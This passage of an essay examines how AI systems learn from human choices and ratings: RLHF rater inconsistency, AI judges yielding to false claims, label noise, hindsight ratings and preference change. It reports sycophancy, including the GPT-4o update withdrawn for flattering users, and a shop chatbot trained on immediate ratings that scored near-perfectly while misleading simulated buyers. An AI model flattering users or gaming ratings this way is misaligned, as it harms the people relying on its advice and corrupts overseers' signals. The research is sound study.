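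| Compared with a person's stated values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Values in posts from accounts the person follows | 0.30 |
| Values that X's algorithm amplified from among those posts | −0.15 |

People mostly chose to follow accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that did not. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

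Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to fit their values, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People often reply to a post because they object to it. Replies made up only 7 percent of the recorded engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A user who argues with posts she dislikes may therefore be shown more of them, and if she argues with those too, her replies may be counted as further signs that she enjoys such posts.

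This account is plausible but unproven. The evidence about individual engagement comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and the researchers did not test whether replies cause the mismatch. If the account is right, the user in this example has no conflict between an impulsive and a reflective self, and she may be happy to have argued. The algorithm has drawn the wrong conclusion from her behavior, like an observer who assumes that Sam ate the wasabi because she likes it.

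### How ratings train an AI model

AI companies collect more deliberate judgments than clicks, because they pay people to compare a model's answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps:

1. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these judgments by giving every answer a score.
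3. The company adjusts the original model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

The reward model typically uses the noisy-rational formula, with the scores as the rewards and β set to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual judgments as probable as possible. For example, if 73 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score ends up about 1 point higher than B's. As with the renters and the two flats, the formula treats the other 27 percent the same way whether they made a mistake or wanted something different.

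Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, identify three assumptions in RLHF: each rater has a preference between the two answers, the task captures that preference, and combining the ratings recovers the right signal when raters disagree. They note that critics have mostly attacked the third, since people with different values may reasonably prefer different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues are more concerned that some raters may have no preference to report.

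A fourth assumption is that raters can judge how useful an answer is when they read it, before anyone has acted on it. Someone who compares two pieces of advice about a family quarrel never finds out how the quarrel ended. Her rating is at best a forecast of how useful the advice will be, and may only reflect how pleasant it was to read.

### Defending an answer they had rejected

If raters have firm preferences, they should notice when someone attributes the opposite preference to them. A preprint from March 2026 describes a test of this, using a version of the photograph trick. Fifty participants recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had compiled for RLHF. After some of these choices, they saw the answer they had picked on a new page and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times each, they were shown the answer they had rejected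 instead.

Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases. They missed it or let it pass in the other 91 percent, and their written responses show that these cases were not all alike.

| What participants wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| They had not chosen this answer | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
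| Reasons too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people who were shown the answer they had rejected still explained their original choice. They must have remembered something they liked about that choice, even though they did not object to the swap. People clearly adopted the rejected answer in only about a fifth of the explanations. The preprint also counts a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the answer was not theirs, so someone who just complained that the answer was poor is counted as having missed the swap.

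The experiment is small. The 91 percent figure is also less precise than its reported range of 86 to 94 percent suggests, because that range treats all 200 swaps as independent, although each person contributed four. The participants were not professional raters, and they could see only one answer when they gave their reasons, whereas professional raters can often see both throughout.

More importantly, nobody swaps the answers in ordinary RLHF. Companies usually record which answer the rater picked and do not ask why, so a rater who would fall for the trick may still have picked the answer she preferred. The preprint is reasonable evidence that people hold these preferences loosely and could be talked into others. It does not show that 91 percent of ratings, or any other particular share, are meaningless. To measure that share, researchers would have to ask people to repeat their comparisons.

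Some developers use AI models as judges instead of people, and the preprint reports similar tests on fifteen of them. Each model chose between two answers and was then told it had chosen the other one. The models accepted this false claim in 0 to 34 percent of cases, depending on the model. But when the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, the rate in some models rose from near zero to over 50 percent, which suggests that these models had been checking the claim against that reasoning. When the researchers correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, nearly all the models gave in. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, were old or small by 2026, so stronger judges may do better.

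### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Drawing on earlier survey research, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who had judged the same thing more than once. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid seeming ignorant.

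The researchers first used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers from 1 to 100. When the same person had scored two very similar exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points about 20 percent of the time. In 44 of these cases, the prompt and the answer were exactly the same. One person said "Hello" to a model three times, got the same polite greeting each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. That person may have found the answer balanced one time and evasive the other.

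Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 57 percent of the 44 inconsistent scores, and had made one up on the spot in 32 percent. They based this classification partly on the content being scored, so they treated a greeting as something nobody could have a stable view about. This helps explain why all the inconsistent scores for trivial content ended up in the "no real preference" group.

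In another dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in about 17 percent of comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls to raise its output, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical terms. Inattention doesn't obviously explain these differences, because the dataset excluded people who failed attention checks. But the result comes from only three pairs of requests, and raters may have seen differences between the paired requests that the researchers did not.

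A company could drop inconsistent raters to clean its data, but doing so also changes the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Dropping the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not harmless noise, which would leave consistent and inconsistent raters with the same average scores. But the scale may explain part of the difference, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Some of the less consistent raters may also sincerely hold more permissive views, and dropping them would make an AI model stricter without making it reflect people's views more accurately. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether dropping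 inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

Raters can each be consistent and still interpret a question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. If each keeps to one meaning, all three will pass tests of their own consistency, but a company that averages their ratings will be combining judgments of three different qualities.

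### Can enough ratings cancel out the errors?

Machine learning researchers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a reward model does not need every rating to be right, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

Suppose that 90 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but that carelessness reverses a share s of the recorded ratings at random. The share of recorded ratings in favour of A is then

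0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s.

If s is 30 percent, this comes to 66 percent. A's lead shrinks, but A stays ahead until half of the ratings are reversed. Raters with no preference also do little harm, as long as they pick at random. Their ratings split evenly and pull the two scores together, which is the right result when nobody cares which answer they get.

The March 2026 preprint tested this by training two reward models on about 160,000 comparisons, with some of the labels reversed at random. The gap between the scores for better and worse answers halved when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and when about 33 percent were wrong for the larger one. With 30 percent of labels reversed, the models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by only 4.5 percentage points. The preprint presents this as a warning that the usual accuracy test hides the damage, but it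 also supports the reply, since the models still mostly ranked the answers correctly. Both models were tiny by commercial standards, and the results suggest that larger ones may tolerate more errors.

Random errors still do some harm. As more labels were reversed, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent reversed. When the labels carry less information about quality, a reward model may rely more on features that are easier to detect.

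Taking a majority vote fails when many raters make the same mistake. If each rater independently has a 60 percent chance of picking the better answer, a majority of 101 raters will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if a confident tone misleads people so that each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time, and hiring more raters would make it wrong even more often.

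Anchoring and forecasting errors can be systematic, since they often push many people the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that errors in ratings are also systematic, because they depend on how the answers are worded and how the task is designed. They accept that a better model of raters' errors might correct for this, but someone would first have to identify those errors.

The last step of RLHF can also magnify a small bias. In this step, the company adjusts its model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Suppose correct facts add 2 points to an answer's score and a compliment to the user adds only 0.2. If the model already gets most of its facts right, adding compliments may be the easiest way left to raise the score, and the model can do that in every conversation.

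RLHF has nevertheless produced models that hundreds of millions of people find useful, which would be hard to explain if ratings were mostly noise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the errors may not matter for everyday requests, or that models learn sound patterns despite them. They also point out that companies often test models with the same kinds of ratings they used for training. Those tests would share the same errors.

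### The update that users liked

Flattery is the best-documented bias that models learn from ratings. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval for its own sake, often through overly flattering or agreeable answers.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

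OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thought this signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But it now believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' feedback probably made the problem worse, because it can favour agreeable answers.

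OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using the model's memory of past conversations, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Nobody outside the company can check how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the decision to release the model is clear evidence that favourable ratings can mislead. OpenAI trusted them over the concerns of a few experts, then withdrew the model within days.

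OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment is pleasant at once, but the harm from bad advice comes later, and the user may never connect it to the advice. A thumbs-up therefore records part of the benefit and little of the harm. The critique *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* pointed out that OpenAI did not promise in its longer explanation to stop using such feedback as a reward signal.

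Sycophancy continued after that update. In May 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of them overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Among other things, the classifier checked whether Claude kept to its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. Users can seldom check answers about relationships or spirituality, so they may be especially likely to judge an answer by how it makes them feel.

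### Liking a companion and benefiting from it

People's ratings of an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, raise the same problem over a longer period. Many users say their companions help them. In interviews reported in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one woman said her companion had made her more emotionally stable and more reliable about taking her medication. Another user said he had relied on medication to cope with anxiety and exams until his companion helped him manage the stress. He then stopped taking the medication and gave up therapy.

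Both users would presumably rate their companions highly. The woman describes a change her doctor would welcome. The man could be describing a recovery or the start of a relapse, and we can't tell which from his satisfaction at the time of the interview. He might also judge it poorly later, because people tend to remember their past feelings as consistent with their present ones.

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, describes existing findings on well-being as contradictory. It proposes that companions intensify whatever emotional state a person is already in, so the same system can leave one user better off and another worse off. If that is right, the average rating could be excellent even if the system seriously harms a minority of users.

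Interviews like these can show what users value, but they are weak evidence that companions benefit them. People in a relationship with a companion have chosen to stay in it, so the interviews are less likely to include someone who felt worse and deleted the app. They also can't show how the same people would have felt without a companion.

A better test would randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, such as a warm, agreeable one and a franker one. Researchers would ask participants how much they liked and trusted their version, and months later measure how they were doing, for example how lonely they were and how often they saw friends. A company could safely train on people's ratings if they preferred the version that left them better off, but if they preferred the other one, training on their ratings would make the assistant more harmful.

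The timing of the measurements would matter too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that the effects of these relationships depend on dose and exposure, so a rating given after one conversation may miss them. Researchers should also ask separately whether people enjoy their companion and whether they feel drawn back to it, because people can want something without liking it. A company that counted only return visits would consider a companion successful even if people enjoyed it less each month but could not leave it alone.

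## What would be a better basis than raw choices and ratings?

People usually click and rate before they know how things will turn out. Companies could instead learn from people who have already had the experience, or use algorithms that estimate people's biases along with their values. Researchers have also proposed changing when and how companies ask for ratings, and giving AI models a goal other than satisfying preferences.

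### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

A chatbot can influence how useful a rater expects its advice to be. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that RLHF therefore rewards chatbots for raising false hopes. They propose waiting for the rating until the rater has seen the outcome. Letting real people act on bad advice would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulate what happens next:

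1. A user asks the chatbot about some products and decides whether to buy one.
2. A second AI model, called a world model, works out the result, such as whether the product meets the user's needs.
3. The rater sees this result and then rates the chatbot.
4. The developers train the chatbot on these ratings, as in ordinary RLHF.

The method relies on keeping the simulated result independent of the chatbot's claims. A chatbot can convince a buyer that a television has 8K resolution, but that does not change the television she gets in the simulation.

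Liang and colleagues tested this in an imaginary shop where only the chatbot could see the products' features. Each user needed a particular feature. The researchers scored the benefit to the user as 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if her purchase lacked the feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. Someone who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,200 would score 0.8.

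During training, another AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users and gave the ratings. The table shows the results for one small chatbot, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Average rating | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, chatbot as its own world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

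The chatbot trained on immediate ratings got almost perfect scores while leading its simulated users to buy the wrong things. Liang and colleagues then randomly assigned 200 real people to use a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot twice, before and after those who had bought a product learned whether it had the feature they needed.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
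|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

People initially liked the two chatbots about equally, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. On average, users of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing.

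This is good evidence that hindsight discourages false claims about products. It does not show that hindsight corrects people's forecasts of their feelings, because the researchers told participants what to look for and then told them whether their purchase had it. A buyer who learns that her television has 8K resolution still doesn't know how much she will enjoy it. Participants who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so they had no basis for lowering their rating of a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

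A rater who has to judge feelings needs to see much more of the outcome. Suppose each month in a flat is worth between 0 and 1 to a tenant, and she counts each month at 90 percent of the one before. All the months together are worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. After n months, the part she has not yet experienced could still be worth up to

0.9ⁿ / (1 − 0.9).

That is about 2.8 after one year and 0.2 after three. Liang and colleagues use a similar calculation to prove that hindsight ratings get closer to ideal ones as the rater sees further ahead. But they assume that the rater judges what she has seen correctly, apart from random noise. A real tenant looking back over three years would rely on her fallible memory.

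Simulation avoids the wait, but the ratings are only as good as the world model. As Liang and colleagues argue, the chatbot cannot exploit errors in the world model by misleading the user, but the errors still affect what it learns. If the world model wrongly assumes that large flats make tenants happier, raters will see happy tenants and reward the chatbot for recommending large flats.

Common training methods can also make a world model less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted the risk of a hazard to within 2.4 percentage points. After researchers trained it further on a truthful judge's comparisons, using the noisy-rational formula for two options, it gave a total probability of 33 to 43 percent to outcomes that never occurred in the situation described. Training the model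 on actual outcomes kept this figure at or below 1.4 percent. The experiment did not test hindsight ratings, but it suggests that developers should check a world model against real outcomes before trusting its simulations.

Real users sometimes provide hindsight without being asked. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a longer answer and complains. The method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its original answer with and without the complaint in its context. If the complaint makes a word less probable, that word was probably part of the mistake, so training discourages it. The complaint is real, unlike a simulated outcome, but it comes within moments, and a user may need months to find out that advice about her job was bad.

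### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

RLHF also depends on an assumption about how people turn what they want into answers. Researchers usually try to change the assumption to better match how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to answer in the way the assumption predicts.

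Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short stretches of two routes. One way to compare the stretches is by the points earned in each. Another is by how many points the driver's decisions give up compared with the best possible play. In an invented example, the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination, and each stretch is three moves long.

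| | Route A: away from the destination, past a coin | Route B: straight towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Points so far | −2 | −3 |
| Best total still possible | 35 | 40 |
| Points given up | 5 | 0 |

Someone who adds up points prefers A, and someone who judges the decisions prefers B. An algorithm that assumes people add up points could infer that someone who prefers B dislikes coins.

The researchers tried three ways of influencing how people compared the routes. They displayed the relevant calculation beside each route, taught people to do it themselves, or changed only the question. In the last case, they replaced the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". The table shows whether answers moved significantly towards the intended method.

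| Method | People per group | Adding up points | Judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the calculation | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Showing the calculation works only if the researchers already know what each outcome is worth, which is what RLHF is supposed to find out. Teaching and rewording are more practical, but most of the groups are very small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to judge decisions and then learning a second game tired people out. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to draw attention to where a route ended made people judge the decisions more instead.

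When people had learned to add up points, their answers fit the assumed method more closely, but the algorithm learned to play the game less well from them. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the right reward function from such answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences, not what those people want. That claim is reasonable in a game where the researchers decide what a coin is worth. It is less certain when a company trains people to rate advice about careers or marriages. People who argued for altered political answers had moved towards those answers a week later, so practice in defending a particular way of judging might also change what raters value. If a rater had no preference to begin with, training could lead her to give consistent answers that mostly reflect her instructions.

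A safer way to use this research would be to ask people several questions and record the answers separately. In one example from the research, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying a ticket is a poor decision. A tenant who says separately whether she enjoyed her year and whether she chose well tells an observer more than she would by giving one overall rating.

### What would she want if she knew more?

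If mistaken beliefs distort people's choices, an AI system could try to act on what people would want without the mistakes. In a 1986 article, the philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton thought that what is good for the traveller depends on what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error, which in this case would be clear fluids.

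More precisely, Railton asked what the informed traveller would want his actual, uninformed self to want. A traveller who knew everything about a city would not need a guidebook, but he would want his uninformed self to carry one.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed something similar for all of humanity. He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

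The idea is easiest to apply when someone lacks a particular fact. If the flat-hunter timed her commute on a Sunday, an assistant can tell her how long it takes on a weekday and see whether she changes her mind. An algorithm could also allow for people still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) formalises this problem with an observer who sees only a person's actions, not the rewards she is learning from. Her early choices may be experiments, so the observer should not interpret all her choices in the same way.

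Full information is much harder to imagine. The philosopher Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person with complete, vivid knowledge of every life she could lead might be so changed that her actual self would have no reason to accept her advice. A flat-hunter who knew what it was like to live as a nun, a soldier and a film star might not care about a spare room. Railton's approach is based on what this informed version would want for the actual flat-hunter, which helps, but the actual flat-hunter still needs a reason to trust the informed version's judgment.

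The order in which a person learns things could also affect what she ends up wanting, a problem David Sobel discussed in 1994. Given the same facts, the flat-hunter might find the small flat cramped if she imagined living in the large one first, or the large flat wasteful if she started with the small one. Making her forget each life before she imagined the next would remove the effect of order, but then she could not compare them.

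*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related objection to giving an AI system a procedure for reflection. People's behaviour cannot show which procedure is right, and the same procedure may lead to different values in a world that AI has transformed. Other critics doubt that reflection leads to a single result. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticises the assumption that idealised wishes are truer than people's present, messy ones.

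*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a more modest approach: AI systems must always be accurate, honest and competent, and follow predictable rules, because these qualities help people pursue almost any goal. Developers can already check some of this, such as whether a model's factual claims are true, but they have no such check for claims about what humanity would want after ideal reflection. The rules would forbid an AI system from lying even if it concluded that wiser people would approve.

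This makes informed preferences safer to rely on when the person can receive the information herself. If an assistant corrects the flat-hunter's mistake about a fact and then asks her again, she can tell it if it has misunderstood her. But she has no good way to correct it if it only predicts what she would want after years of reflection.

### When the system changes the person

An AI system can also change a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. In the model, a person's reward function depends on her current state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

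In one of their cases, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates each exposure at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each exposure at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, three exposures in a row total −300 by Bob's initial ratings and +300 by his ratings as a conspiracy theorist.

| Whose ratings count | Three exposures | Doing nothing |
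|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

A system that maximises either Bob's ratings at each moment or his ratings at the end will make him a conspiracy theorist. Using his original ratings avoids this, but if he starts out believing in conspiracies, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and pull him back if he loses interest.

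Original preferences can also lead someone into a life he comes to dislike. In another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him in that life, however unhappy he is.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case aren't enough to establish that his original preferences are the right ones. We could keep the same numbers and replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that Bob hates until he learns to love music. Many people would then think he should have the lessons.

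Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a system could pursue and found a weakness in each.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | It may change her so that she is easier to satisfy |
| Her final preferences | It can ignore all her earlier objections |
| Her original preferences | It may stop her from changing her mind |
| The preferences she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on them |
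| Her preferences at each moment, without changing how they develop | It may be able to do very little |
| Her immediate preferences, ignoring the future | It may still use tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| One set of preferences that someone has judged correct | Someone has to decide which set that is |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have | It may be able to do nothing at all |

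They place coherent extrapolated volition in the seventh row. Under the last objective, the system may act only in ways that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system. This constraint protects Bob from conspiracy theories but also rules out the piano lessons.

Planning further ahead does not solve the problem either. Optimizing only for the next click can favor clickbait, and a longer planning horizon may discourage it by taking into account users' later loss of trust. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to benefit from changing someone's preferences. In Bob's case, with his ratings counted at each moment, exposing him becomes worthwhile only from the third round.

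Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can limit a system to actions that are good by every version of a person's preferences, which may leave it almost useless, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The paper's examples are simple and invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. But Carroll and colleagues already assume that the system knows exactly how a person's preferences will change, so more data about the person would not remove the trade-off.

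Hindsight ratings have the same weakness as the second objective. They protect a rater from false expectations, but if the system has changed what she wants, she may sincerely approve of the result. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also judges outcomes by a person's later preferences, but adds limits on how far a system may change her. Someone still has to set those limits, and a limit strict enough to protect Bob from conspiracy theories might also prevent the kind of change a good teacher brings about in a student.

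### Agreeing on what a good assistant does

People often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, even though they have no formula for weighing a friend's past wishes against her future ones. They rely partly on shared ideas of how a good friend behaves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should similarly follow standards suited to its role instead of trying to maximise anyone's preferences.

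*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) uses three assumptions to summarise the view that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject: preferences adequately represent human values, being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and matching AI models to preference data is a good way to make them safe. They accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against price. They think it fails for a general assistant that helps someone over many years, because that person's preferences may change, conflict or leave some options unranked.

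They suggest several standards for such an assistant. It should not assume it knows what someone wants, or that she will want the same thing in another situation. When she faces a hard choice, it should help her understand her options without pretending to know which is best. It should respect her deeper values as well as her immediate requests, and let those values develop without manipulating them. It should also refuse to harm other people.

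An assistant that followed these standards would tell the flat-hunter the weekday commuting time and perhaps how other tenants feel about the journey. It would not secretly book the small flat, even if it had calculated that renters overrate large ones. She might still choose badly, but the assistant could treat her well without knowing whether she was making a mistake.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly in this way. Companies often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy receiving it, so the ratings are evidence about a standard. Training raters is also easier to defend in this case. When a rater is asked to judge truthfulness and not to report her preferences, teaching her to check facts first doesn't override those preferences.

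When a system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate the standards it follows. In their example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted stories, but counting those answers would leave out the copyright holders, who could reasonably demand a veto. They also think people can agree on a few rules more easily than on a ranking of everything that could happen. If people have not agreed on rules, a system could follow ones they would hypothetically agree to.

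Hypothetical agreement has much of the same difficulty as informed preferences, because someone has to predict what people would accept and under what conditions. Even real agreement has to come from what people say and do. A vote on a rule can depend on its wording, and people can defend a moral principle they have just rejected if someone secretly switches their answers. *The Specification Trap* adds that rules for settling disagreements about values are themselves values, so people will disagree about the rules too.

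These objections show that standards do not avoid the problem of learning from human judgments. But people can read a public rule, argue about it and see what it would mean in particular cases before they accept it, and they can change it when it works badly. Millions of quick, private ratings give them little chance to do any of this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sets out an argument and a research programme but no experiment comparing the two approaches, so how much better the results would be is unknown.

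Much of the original task also remains when an assistant has standards to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it still has to learn what each user wants, separately from learning how to help. An assistant required to respect the flat-hunter's values would still need to find out whether she wants a spare room for her father and how long a commute she would accept to have one.
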